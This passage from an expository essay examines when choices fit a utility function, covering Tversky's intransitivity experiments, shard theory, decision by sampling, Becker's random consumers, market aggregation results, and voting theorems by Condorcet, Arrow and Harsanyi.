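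If we say that someone prefers the gamble they choose more than half the time, six of the eight had intransitive preferences. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Another said afterwards that he chose the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the higher chance when they weren't. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

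In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the participants for showing the pattern, 15 out of 36. About 31% of their choices among sets of three applicants formed cycles. He estimated that transitive preferences with some random variation would have produced about 20%, and the rule of ignoring small differences about 30%.

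These experiments were meant to test whether cycles could be produced reliably, and they don't show how common cycles are. Whether they produced cycles at all is also disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examine Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. One difficulty is that a person's ranking may vary from day to day. Suppose someone ranks three gambles, from best to worst, as x, y, z on a third of days, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. Their preferences are transitive every day, but over time they choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two thirds of the time each.

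The participant who usually chose e over a may have had a transitive ranking on every occasion, but not always the same one. A transitive ranking can contain at most four of the five preferences in that cycle, so the five percentages should then add up to no more than 400% on average. They add up to 410%, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's result stayed controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking. Later experiments suggest that few people ignore small differences as strictly as Tversky's rule requires. Birnbaum (2010) tested whether two changes, each too small to reverse a choice alone, can reverse it together, and found that most people do combine information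 in this way. Very few showed the cycles that a variant of Tversky's rule predicts.

### Tversky's condition for transitivity

Tversky also asked when a chooser who compares options one attribute at a time will have transitive preferences. In his model, she finds the difference between two options on each attribute. She then uses a function φ to decide how much a difference of that size counts, and adds up the results. She prefers x to y if

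φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0

Here u₁(x) is the value she places on x's first attribute, and each attribute has its own φ.

Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, the chooser's preferences are transitive if and only if every φ is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its importance. Each φ then multiplies differences by a fixed weight, and the sum becomes a total for x minus a total for y, where the total is a utility function. With two attributes, the preferences are transitive if both attributes have the same φ, apart from a change of units.

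A chooser who violates this condition can have cyclic preferences even if she takes every difference into account. Suppose she squares each difference, keeps its sign and adds the results, so that large differences count disproportionately. She compares K = (2, 1, 0), L = (0, 2, 1) and M = (1, 0, 2). K is 2 points better than L on the first attribute and 1 point worse on each of the others, so it wins by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. L beats M and M beats K by the same margin. If she added the unsquared differences instead, all three would tie.

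As Tversky notes, such cycles are impossible for someone who scores each option separately and chooses the one with the higher score. He suggests that how information is presented affects which method people use. Voters are more likely to form an overall judgement of each political candidate if each one presents all their views in a separate appearance, and more likely to compare candidates issue by issue if all the candidates discuss one issue at a time.

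### Fixed and shifting weights

The same reasoning applies to influences within a single mind. Suppose someone's choice of snack depends on pleasure and health. A cake scores 3 for pleasure and 0 for health, and a fruit salad scores 0 for pleasure and 2 for health. If each influence always has the same weight, the weighted total is a utility function, even if very different processes produce the scores.

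In a bakery, her weights are (1, 1), so the cake beats the fruit salad by 3 to 2. After a run, health counts double, so her weights are (1, 2) and the fruit salad beats the cake by 4 to 3. Neither snack has changed, so no utility function over the two snacks fits both choices.

Shifting weights don't always reverse a choice. Here the cake wins as long as health has less than 1.5 times the weight of pleasure. But with enough options, even a small shift will reverse a preference somewhere. Suppose one snack scores 5 for pleasure and 0 for health, and another scores 0 for pleasure and 4 for health. If the relative weight of health rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the second snack's total rises from 4.8 to 5.2, overtaking the first snack's total of 5.

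A chooser who switches between two standards can still be coherent, depending on what triggers the switch. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe someone who does the most moral thing she can unless it would harm her too much, in which case she does what is best for herself. Suppose she can give £50 to charity or buy a concert ticket, and she gives the money. If she could also donate a kidney, that would be the most moral option, but it would harm her too much, so she would switch to self-interest and buy the ticket. Adding an option that she rejects would change her choice between the other two.

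Now suppose she switches to self-interest only when none of her options is moral enough. A single ranking then fits all her choices. The options that meet her moral standard come first, ordered by how moral they are, and the others come below them, ordered by self-interest.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI safety, proposed in 2022 that human values consist of influences like these, which they call *shards*. According to their *shard theory*, reward strengthens the mental processes that led to it, especially in situations like the one where the reward came. A child who has enjoyed juice may come to reach for it whenever she sees it, but when her parents are watching, an influence towards pleasing them may take over. The theory also applies to AI systems trained by reward, which raises the question of whether their shards would eventually combine into one utility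 function.

One reason to expect this is that shifting weights can waste things that all the shards care about. Suppose the snacker has the fruit salad, and someone in the bakery offers to swap it for the cake. She accepts. After her run, someone offers to swap the cake for a slightly smaller fruit salad, which scores (0, 1.9). With her new weights it beats the cake by 3.8 to 3, so she accepts again. She now has less fruit than she started with and no more pleasure. With fixed weights, she would never have made both trades. In Grace's argument, this kind of waste gives a system or its makers a reason to change how it chooses.

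Resolute choice could have a similar effect. If the snacker plans her whole day in the morning and keeps to the plan, her choices in the bakery and after the run will both fit the weights she had in the morning.

But she can avoid the loss without fixing her weights, by working backwards as the academic did with the dean's offers. She would see that taking the cake leads to the smaller fruit salad and refuse the swap. If shards seldom affect the same decision, or rarely waste anything, there would be little pressure for their weights to become fixed.

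Some shifts in weight are reasonable. Food is worth more to a hungry person, and a child has good reason to act differently when her parents are nearby. If we include hunger in the description of the options, the choices may fit one utility function without any change to the shards. We would have to fix that description in advance to avoid another version of Shah's recipe.

Even in situations that recur often, where the pressure to settle should be strongest, the argument does not predict which utility function would result. The snacker would avoid the loss either with equal fixed weights, which would make her always choose the cake, or with double weight on health, which would make her always choose the fruit.

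### Decision by sampling

A process with no scale of value can also produce a utility-like curve. Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, propose that people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts that come to mind. Each comparison establishes only which amount is larger. The value of an amount is the proportion of the other amounts that it exceeds.

Suppose someone values a payment by the share of remembered payments it exceeds, and remembers receiving £5, £10, £15, £20, £30, £50, £80, £150, £400 and £1,500. A payment of £100 exceeds seven of these ten, so its value is 0.7. A payment of £200 is worth 0.8 and £1,000 is worth 0.9. The second £100 adds far less than the first, and the next £800 adds the same as the second £100. Economists usually describe this pattern with a concave utility function. Here it arises because the person remembers many small payments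 and few large ones.

Stewart and colleagues looked for the same imbalance in the payments people receive. In a random sample of a year's credits to accounts at a large British bank, small credits were far more common than large ones. If people's memories reflect these amounts, £1,000 should be worth less than twice as much as £500. Small debits were even more common relative to large ones, because people tend to get paid in lump sums and spend in small amounts. A loss therefore ranks higher among the losses people remember than a gain of the same size ranks among the gains they remember. This would explain why losses often matter more to people than equal gains.

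They applied the idea to probabilities too. They asked 40 people what chance they would attach to each of 71 phrases, such as "highly unlikely", and counted how often each phrase described a probability in a large collection of English texts. Phrases for very low and very high chances were the most common. Ranking a probability among them therefore exaggerates small chances and understates large ones, as people often do when choosing between gambles. When they fitted a standard formula to the resulting curve, its one parameter was 0.59, compared with 0.56, 0.61 and 0.71 in three earlier studies of choices between gambles.

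The match is impressive because the researchers built the curve without using any choices between gambles. But they had to assume that bank records and printed phrases reflect what people remember, and that people sample their memories at random. They admit that random sampling is probably wrong, because recent and similar amounts should come to mind more easily. To explain why people are more patient about large sums, they also have to assume that large sums remind people of long delays.

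The curve also describes only an average. If the person judging £100 brings just five amounts to mind, and £100 has a 0.7 chance of exceeding each, it will exceed all five about one time in six, and two or fewer about as often. She may therefore value the same payment very differently on different days.

When options have more than one attribute, a change in what people remember can reverse their choices. Suppose one job pays £30,000 with 30 days' holiday, and another pays £34,000 with 25. An applicant compares each job with ten salaries and ten holiday allowances that she remembers, and adds the share of salaries it beats to the share of allowances it beats. One of the salaries lies between £30,000 and £34,000, so the better-paid job leads by 0.1 on pay. Two of the allowances lie between 25 and 30 days, so the other job leads by 0.2 on holiday, and she prefers it. After she reads some job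 advertisements, four of the ten salaries she remembers lie between the two. The better-paid job now leads by 0.4 on pay, so she prefers that one instead.

A change in her memories has the same effect as a shift in weights. With a fixed set of memories she would have a utility function over jobs, but her memories change as she goes about her life. So Stewart and colleagues expect people's valuations to be "highly malleable" and not to follow the stable ordering of standard economic theory.

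### How many orderings does it take?

When no single ranking fits a chooser, one might say that she has several and uses different ones at different times. In a well-known example, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also includes frogs' legs. Two rankings explain her choices, and the explanation makes sense if frogs' legs are a sign of a good kitchen, where the steak is worth ordering.

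Kalai and colleagues say that a set of rankings fits a chooser if, for every possible menu, her choice is the best option on the menu according to at least one of the rankings. They prove that with N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to fit any pattern of choices.

To construct the rankings, we pick some option that she doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other options, we write down a ranking with that option first and the one we picked second. The diner takes steak from the full menu of three dishes, so we can pick chicken. The two rankings are:

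- steak, chicken, frogs' legs;
- frogs' legs, chicken, steak.

One of these rankings puts steak first, the other puts frogs' legs first, and both put chicken second. Any choice of steak or frogs' legs fits the ranking that puts that dish first. She chooses chicken only when at least one other dish is missing from the menu, and that choice fits a ranking that puts a missing dish first. The two rankings would therefore have fitted whatever she had chosen from the smaller menus.

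N − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of choices, so the explanation is informative only if fewer rankings are enough. Kalai and colleagues show that as the number of options grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. A chooser whose choices among a thousand options could be explained by two rankings would therefore be very unusual.

The number of rankings is a poor measure of how simple a chooser is, though. Someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a simple rule, but explaining their choices from all the possible selections from 1,000 slices takes ten rankings. When there are a great many candidates, a voter who always chooses the middle one on a left-right scale needs almost as many rankings as there are candidates. Kalai and colleagues accept that their count is crude, and point out that the explanation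 of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ranking applies.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a complete theory of how a person's different "selves" combine their preferences into one decision usually has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves. The number of selves needed to guarantee a fit grows in proportion to the number of times the person's choices depart from a single ranking. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), shows that under one further assumption, at most five selves are generally needed for each departure.

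The same problem affects shard theory if an observer can add a new shard after every surprising choice. To make a falsifiable claim about the diner, we would have to say beforehand that she has two rankings and that which one she uses depends on whether frogs' legs are on the menu. We could then predict that she will still order steak if the restaurant adds an omelette she likes less than steak and chicken, and will go back to chicken if it removes the frogs' legs.

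## When averaging over many choosers gives consistent choice

A market's purchases are the sum of what many people buy, and this total can be consistent even if no individual buyer's choices are. It can also be inconsistent when every buyer chooses consistently.

### Random shoppers

Gary Becker showed the first effect in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). He imagined consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random, like the random shopper who broke the weak axiom one time in nine.

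Suppose such a consumer has an income of m, and rice and beans cost p and q a kilo. She spends a random share s of her income on rice, with every share between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the rest on beans. She therefore buys

sm/p kilos of rice and (1 − s)m/q kilos of beans.

The average share is 1/2, so the average purchase of a large crowd will be close to

m/(2p) kilos of rice and m/(2q) kilos of beans.

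A single consumer would buy exactly this bundle if she maximised U(r, b) = r × b, where r and b are her kilos of rice and beans. She spends pr on rice and qb on beans, and the product of these two sums is pq × rb. Since the prices p and q are fixed, maximising rb also maximises this product. The two sums add up to m, and two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal, so she spends half her income on each food.

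When each shopper has £12, rice costs £1 a kilo and beans cost £2, the crowd buys an average of 6 kilos of rice and 3 of beans. When the prices are swapped, it buys an average of 3 kilos of rice and 6 of beans. Each bundle would have cost £15 at the other prices, which is over budget, so the averages don't contradict each other. The crowd doesn't have to be large. The average of two random shoppers violates the weak axiom about one time in 20, and the average of ten violates it about one time in 900.

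Individuals can remain erratic even when their average behaviour is consistent. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated consumers who chose at random with an income of 100, and halved the price of one good from 2 to 1. Of the 14 consumers whose purchases he lists, four bought less of the good after it became cheaper, but the average purchase in the whole simulated group rose from 22.7 to 42.6.

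The shares don't have to be equally likely either. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) allows the average share spent on the first good to be any number a between 0 and 1, with any spread around it. Average demand then matches that of a consumer who maximises rᵃ × b¹⁻ᵃ. Some shoppers could toss coins while others follow habits or horoscopes, as long as the average share stays the same when prices and incomes change. The same calculation works for any number of goods.

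It is therefore useful to describe the crowd as maximising r × b, even though nobody in it ranks bundles. The function ranks bundles that we fixed in advance, and it predicts that the crowd will buy an average of 5 kilos of each food if both cost £1 a kilo and everyone has £10.

Becker's other example was the *inert* consumer, who tries to buy whatever she bought last time. Suppose inert shoppers start out spread evenly along the week 1 budget line, so they buy 6 kilos of rice on average. In week 2, the price of rice doubles and the price of beans halves. The third of them who bought no more than 4 kilos of rice can still afford their old bundles and keep them. The others have to change, and none of them can afford more than 6 kilos of rice. Even if they all buy as much rice as they can, the average falls to

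1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 6 = 4.67 kilos.

The shoppers buy less rice when it becomes dearer, although none of them wanted to respond to the price.

*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) emphasises that this result comes from consumers' budgets, so different consumers could choose by entirely different mechanisms. For firms, Becker relied on the fact that they can't make losses for ever. When the price of a good is higher, more ways of producing it are profitable, so more firms can stay in business and supply rises.

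The essay goes further than Becker and concludes that if demand curves slope downwards whether or not people satisfy their preferences, we can't use market data to work out how well off people are. For example, a crowd of people who all dislike beans but shop at random would still spend half their money on beans.

Becker's argument also works only when a disincentive removes options. In an article for Econlib, Marcus Shera gives the example of a pedestrian who can hand over his wallet to a mugger or keep walking. The threat makes walking on more dangerous, but he can still do it. If he chose between the two at random, the threat would not change how often he walked on.

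### Who sets the prices

Becker's consumers respond to prices that somebody else sets. The economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in *Rational Action and Economic Theory* (1962). According to *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013), Kirzner accepted that random consumers could respond to changing prices as Becker described, but objected that this leaves the prices unexplained. If a shop has sacks of unsold rice, someone has to notice and lower the price. Kirzner thought this required people who revise their plans when the old ones fail. Langlois (2009) similarly argues in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because he presumably left it to firms to notice changes and respond rationally.

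Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think Becker implicitly assumed an auctioneer who calls out prices. They believe later simulations overcome Kirzner's objection because the random traders in them produce the prices themselves.

The best known are by Gode and Sunder (1993), who replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs. According to Ladley's review of models of this kind, Gode and Sunder compared markets of 12 such programs with markets of business students. All the markets were *double auctions*, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name prices at any time, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a value for the good, and each seller had a cost. The unconstrained programs made random offers regardless of these values and costs. The constrained programs also made random offers, but buyers never bid more than their value and sellers never asked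 for less than their cost.

Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. With the constraint, efficiency was close to 100%. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

A small example shows why the constraint is so powerful. Suppose three buyers value a good at £10, £6 and £1, and three sellers can supply it at a cost of £3, £7 and £12. The largest possible gain is £7, which requires the £10 buyer to buy from the £3 seller and nobody else to trade. The constraint rules out any trade at a loss. If the traders continue until no permitted trade is left, the only other possible outcome is that the £10 buyer buys from the £7 seller and the £6 buyer from the £3 seller, for a total gain of £6. Efficiency is therefore at least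 6/7, or about 86%, whatever offers they make. Without the constraint, all six might trade, and the goods would cost the sellers £22 but be worth only £17 to the buyers.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that this constraint belongs to the traders and not to the market. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint, but a buyer may well have more money than the good is worth to her. To stop her from overbidding, the organisers would have to find out her value and take away any money she had above that amount. The natural interpretation is that she refuses any trade that would make her worse off, which is a modest form of rationality.

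They also dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that prices converge to the level at which supply equals demand. In their comparison, the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 with constrained programs and 1.70 with people. A program with simple learning did about as well as people, at 1.74. It used past offers to estimate the chance that others would accept each offer, then made the one with the highest expected gain. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that only some market outcomes hold regardless of how intelligent the traders are.

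The constrained programs have something like preferences, though very crude ones. They compare a price with a value but don't look for the best price. This is enough for the market to come close to maximising the total gain in pounds. That total isn't the sum of the traders' utilities, since £1 may matter much more to one trader than to another. A high efficiency score also doesn't show that the market's purchases would stay consistent if prices and incomes changed.

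Efficiency and consistent demand can occur separately. Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". *Gary Becker, RIP* (2014) says this is true of the slope of demand curves but not of efficiency. Suppose two shoppers buy at random, and one loves rice while the other loves beans. Their average purchases may look like those of a sensible consumer, but they could often both gain by swapping food afterwards. Conversely, everyone can get the best bundle they can afford while their combined purchases fit no utility function.

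### When consistent people make an inconsistent market

Suppose two shoppers each have £12 a week. One wants 6 kilos of beans before she spends anything on rice, and the other wants 6 kilos of rice before she spends anything on beans. Rice costs £1 a kilo and beans £2 a kilo in week 1, and the prices swap in week 2.

| Shopper | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beans first | 0 rice, 6 beans | 3 rice, 6 beans |
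| Rice first | 6 rice, 3 beans | 6 rice, 0 beans |
| Average | 3 rice, 4.5 beans | 4.5 rice, 3 beans |

Each shopper's choices are consistent. In week 2, the first shopper buys what she bought in week 1 plus 3 kilos of rice, a combination she couldn't have afforded in week 1. A utility function that gives 10 points for each of the first six kilos of beans and 1 point for each kilo of rice fits both her choices. The second shopper's choices mirror hers, with rice and beans swapped.

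But the averages violate the weak axiom, because each week's average bundle costs £12 at that week's prices and only £10.50 at the other week's.

The average choice is inconsistent because the price change makes one shopper richer and the other poorer. In week 2, the first shopper gets her beans for half the price and spends what she saves on rice. The second pays twice as much for her rice, so she buys fewer beans. Together they buy more rice and fewer beans, even though rice now costs more and beans cost less. Random shoppers don't have this problem, because the average share of income they spend on each food doesn't depend on prices or income.

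Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s how far this can go. They considered people who earn their income by selling goods they already own. A person's *excess demand* for a good is how much she wants to end up with minus how much she owns. When we add up everyone's excess demands, the totals have three properties:

- They change smoothly, without jumps, as prices change.
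- They stay the same if we multiply all prices by the same number.
- Their total value at current prices is zero, because what people sell pays for what they buy.

According to the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, utility maximisation implies nothing about total excess demand beyond these three properties. For any rule that has them, and any range of prices that stays away from zero, there is a group of consumers, no more numerous than the goods, who each maximise a well-behaved utility function and whose total excess demand follows the rule exactly over that range. A market of perfect maximisers could therefore respond to prices in almost any way.

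The theorem shows what is possible without showing how common it is, and it applies when an observer sees only the totals. Chambers and Echenique (2022) note in *Empirical Welfare Economics* that the theory becomes testable again if the observer also knows each person's initial endowment. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that data on prices and these endowments can contradict the theory.

### What a spread of incomes can do

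Werner Hildenbrand found in 1983 that market demand obeys the *law of demand* if everyone has the same tastes but not the same income, and the number of people at each income never increases as income rises. Under this law, if we multiply the change in each good's price by the change in how much people buy of it, and add up the results for all the goods, the total is never positive.

To see why this works, consider a rise of a penny a kilo in the price of rice. Each person has two reasons to change how much rice she buys. First, rice has become dearer relative to other goods, and this never leads a utility maximiser to buy more of it. Second, she is poorer. If she buys x kilos, she would need x more pence to go on buying what she bought before. Let x′ be how much more rice she would buy with an extra penny of income. Being poorer then reduces her rice purchases by

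x × x′.

The product x × x′, where x is the amount of rice a person buys and x′ is the rate at which that amount rises with income, can be negative, because some people would buy more rice if they were poorer. Hildenbrand's condition ensures that it is not negative on average. The product is half the rate at which x² rises with income. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between £0 and £20. People with no income buy no rice, those with £10 buy 4 kilos, and those with £20 buy only 2 kilos because they prefer other food. As income rises, x² goes from 0 to 16 and then back to 4. The rise is larger than the fall, so the average is positive. When incomes are spread evenly, the average can never be negative, because x² starts at zero and can't go below it. If there are more people at the lower incomes, the rise counts for even more.

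People in the market can have different tastes, as long as incomes are spread in this way within each group that shares the same tastes. The two shoppers with £12 each don't meet this condition, because neither belongs to a group whose incomes start at zero. Real populations often don't either, because the number of people usually rises with income before it falls. Peck points out that Hildenbrand's mathematics resembles Becker's, except that Hildenbrand averages over many different people and Becker over many random choices.

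The law of demand still doesn't guarantee a utility function when there are more than two goods. With two goods, if no two purchases contradict each other, there can't be a longer cycle either. With three goods there can be, as in the earlier example of tea, coffee and juice. Suppose a crowd makes those purchases on average, and the dearest drink costs £4 each day instead of £3:

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of juice | Bought per person |
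|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £4 | One tea |
| 2 | £4 | £2 | £1 | One coffee |
| 3 | £1 | £4 | £2 | One juice |

Between days 1 and 2, the price of tea rises by £2 and the crowd buys one fewer, which contributes −2. The price of coffee rises by £1 and the crowd buys one more, which contributes +1. The crowd buys no juice on either day, so the total is −1, which is negative, as the law of demand requires. The other two pairs of days also give −1. But the three purchases still form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

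For demand that changes smoothly with prices, the missing condition is a symmetry. If we compensate people for any loss of purchasing power, adding a penny to the price of tea must change how much coffee they buy by the same amount as adding a penny to the price of coffee changes how much tea they buy. With two goods, this follows from people spending their whole budget. With three or more, it is a further requirement, and a crowd of maximisers may not meet it.

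### How far a representative consumer can be recovered

Economists often treat a population as one *representative consumer*, whose purchases are the population's average or total. The strictest version requires one utility function that accounts for these purchases however income is divided among the people. This is possible only if moving £1 from one person to another leaves the population's purchases unchanged, because the representative consumer's income stays the same.

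The economist W. M. Gorman worked out what this requires. At any given prices, everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way. If person i has income mᵢ, the amount she buys of each good must have the form

Aᵢ + B × mᵢ,

where Aᵢ and B depend on prices, and B is the same for everyone. When we add up these amounts, only total income matters. The two shoppers fail this test in week 1, because the first would spend an extra pound on rice and the second would spend it on beans. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, say that Gorman's representative consumer "almost never exists" outside special cases, such as a population in which everyone has the same tastes and spends the same proportion of income on each good at every income.

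They study a less strict version, in which the representative consumer's preferences may depend on how income is divided. Their method requires every person to have *homothetic* preferences, meaning that if her income doubles while prices stay the same, she buys twice as much of everything. Tastes can still vary greatly from person to person.

The method uses each person's *expenditure function*, which is the cost of one unit of her utility at given prices. If she spends 30% of her budget on rice, a 1% rise in the price of rice raises this cost by about 0.3%. The share she spends on each good is therefore the slope of the logarithm of her expenditure function with respect to the logarithm of that good's price. The population's share is the average of everyone's shares, weighted by income, so averaging the logarithms of their expenditure functions with the same weights gives a function whose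 slopes are the population's shares. This function is the logarithm of the expenditure function of a possible consumer with homothetic preferences, whose demand matches the population's at all prices.

For example, suppose one person always spends three quarters of her income on rice and another always spends a quarter. If they have equal incomes, their representative consumer spends half her income on rice and maximises r × b. If the first person has two thirds of the total income, the representative consumer spends 7/12 of it on rice and has a different utility function. Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that such a consumer exists for any population with homothetic preferences. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev also cite a converse, published by Michael Jerison in 1984, that homothetic preferences are necessary when incomes are fixed.

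Even a perfect representative consumer may not resemble anyone in the population. A crowd of random shoppers spends half its money on rice on average. So does a crowd of people who each maximise r × b, and so does a crowd in which half the people buy only rice and half buy only beans. If everyone has the same income, all three crowds have the same average demand at every price.

But a fall in prices would not benefit them equally. Suppose everyone has £12 and the price of rice halves. For someone who maximises r × b, this is worth the same as £4.97 of extra income at the old prices. It is worth £12 to someone who eats only rice and nothing to someone who eats only beans, so the average in the divided crowd is £6. This fits Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's general result that the representative consumer's utility gives the lowest estimate of a population's actual gains. The result assumes that people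 maximise utility, so it doesn't cover the random shoppers.

*Robust Hicksian Welfare Analysis under Individual Heterogeneity* (Maes and Malhotra, 2023) tests how much such differences matter in practice, using British household surveys to estimate how price rises affect people's welfare. Compared with the paper's own estimate, which allows for differences between people, treating average purchases as those of one consumer gave an error of 1.4% for food and 25.5% for services. A model that included different tastes but required homothetic preferences, which keep each person's budget shares fixed as income changes, did worse, with errors of 32.4% and 34.6%. For food, then, letting budget shares change with income mattered much more than letting tastes differ.

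Their correction uses the same quantity, x × x′, as Hildenbrand's argument. In week 1, the first shopper buys no rice but would spend an extra pound on it. The second buys 6 kilos but would spend an extra pound on beans. So x × x′ is zero for both. A representative consumer would buy their average of 3 kilos and spend half of an extra pound on rice, so her x × x′ is 1.5. If the price of rice rose, she would buy less of it partly because the higher price had made her poorer, which is not true of either shopper. Surveys usually record each household only once, so nobody can observe x′ directly. Maes and Malhotra instead estimate the average error from how the variation in purchases among people with the same income changes as income rises.

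We could also try to keep the representative consumer by allowing the division of income to change whenever prices do. Chambers and Echenique show that an observer who can choose the division to suit the data can find a representative consumer for almost any population, which they regard as a weakness of the approach. In the extreme case where one of the two shoppers has all the money in both weeks, their combined purchases are just hers, and therefore consistent. To test the claim, we would need to know how income is actually divided. Some households do pool their incomes and divide them again whenever prices change. If the members have agreed to divide the money in whatever way is best for the household as a whole, their combined purchases can fit a single utility function even though their tastes differ.

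## Votes, vetoes and contracts among parts with their own preferences

Before a household can divide its money in the way that is best overall, it has to settle what is best overall. Each member may have a complete and transitive ranking, but the rankings may differ. Committees face the same problem, and so do minds if their parts have preferences of their own. Whether the group's choices fit a utility function depends on how it settles these disagreements.

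### Majority voting

Ann, Ben and Cat have to choose one city for a holiday together.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| Ben | Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam |
| Cat | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Bangkok |

If they vote on two cities at a time, Amsterdam beats Bangkok with the votes of Ann and Cat. Bangkok beats Cardiff with the votes of Ann and Ben, and Cardiff beats Amsterdam with the votes of Ben and Cat. Each member's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

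The dean who charged the academic $20 a swap could also take this group through three swaps and back to its original tickets, as long as the members of each majority thought getting the city they preferred was worth the charge. Each member would vote for two of the three swaps, and all three would end up poorer. Whoever runs the meeting can also decide the result by choosing which two cities compete first, because the third city always beats the winner.

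Cycles require a particular pattern of disagreement. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more members into a ranking for the group, when there are at least three options. According to *Arrow's theorem*, no rule meets all of these conditions:

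- Whatever complete and transitive rankings the members have, the group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting breaks the first condition because it can produce cycles. Adding up points breaks the third condition. Suppose five people each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the cities Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff, and the other two rank them Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam. Bangkok wins with 7 points, against 6 for Amsterdam and 2 for Cardiff. If those two then move Cardiff below Amsterdam, Amsterdam's total rises to 8 and it wins, although nobody has changed which of Amsterdam and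 Bangkok they prefer.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that must work for every possible group, so a particular group can break his third condition and still be coherent. If the five people keep their original totals of 7, 6 and 2, those totals are a utility function, and the group will choose Bangkok whenever it is available. If they recalculate the points each time a city drops out, Amsterdam beats Bangkok by 3 points to 2 once Cardiff is gone. Their choice between the two then depends on whether Cardiff is available, as the diner's choice between steak and chicken depended on whether frogs' legs were on the menu.

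### When the options lie on a line

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting doesn't produce cycles if the members' preferences are *single-peaked*. Suppose the members are choosing how much to spend on a hotel. Their preferences are single-peaked if each member has a favourite amount and, on either side of it, likes amounts less the further they are from it.

If a group has an odd number of members and no ties in their rankings, the median of their favourite amounts beats every other amount in a majority vote. It beats any larger amount because everyone whose favourite is at or below the median votes for it, and they are a majority. It beats any smaller amount by the same argument in reverse. If we remove it, preferences over the remaining amounts are still single-peaked, so one of those amounts beats all the rest. Repeating this step gives the group a complete and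 transitive ranking.

The three travellers' preferences aren't single-peaked, however we arrange the cities on a line. Someone with single-peaked preferences over three options never ranks the middle one last, but whichever city we put in the middle, one of the travellers ranks it last.

Many decisions don't fit on a line. Suppose three people vote on how to divide £12, and each wants as much as possible for herself. A division of (6, 6, 0) loses to (7, 0, 5), because the first and third members gain. That loses to (0, 5, 7), which loses to (6, 6, 0). A household that divided its income by majority vote could therefore keep returning to divisions it had already voted down, even though each member's preferences are simple.

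### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi took a different approach in 1955. He assumed that each member has preferences over lotteries that fit an expected utility function, and that the group does too. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result precisely. The group ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever all its members do, if and only if its utility function has the form

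U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the members' utility functions, the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are zero or positive, and c is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

To see why, suppose one partner in a couple wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Each partner gives their own choice a utility of 1, and gives the other's choice and staying at home 0. As a couple, they give the mountain 3, the sea 2 and home 0. A coin toss between the mountain and the sea then has an expected utility of 1/2 for each partner and 2.5 for the couple. If both partners find a lake as good as the toss, the couple must as well, so the lake's utility for the couple is also 2.5. This equals 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2, or 3 times the first partner's utility plus 2 times the second's. Matching other outcomes with lotteries in this way gives the same weights.

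The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Because the scale of each partner's utilities is arbitrary, we could double the first partner's numbers and halve that partner's weight without changing the couple's preferences. A weight can be zero, so the theorem allows one partner to dictate the couple's preferences. If the couple only has to be indifferent whenever both partners are, weights can be negative, and the couple may prefer an option because one partner dislikes it.

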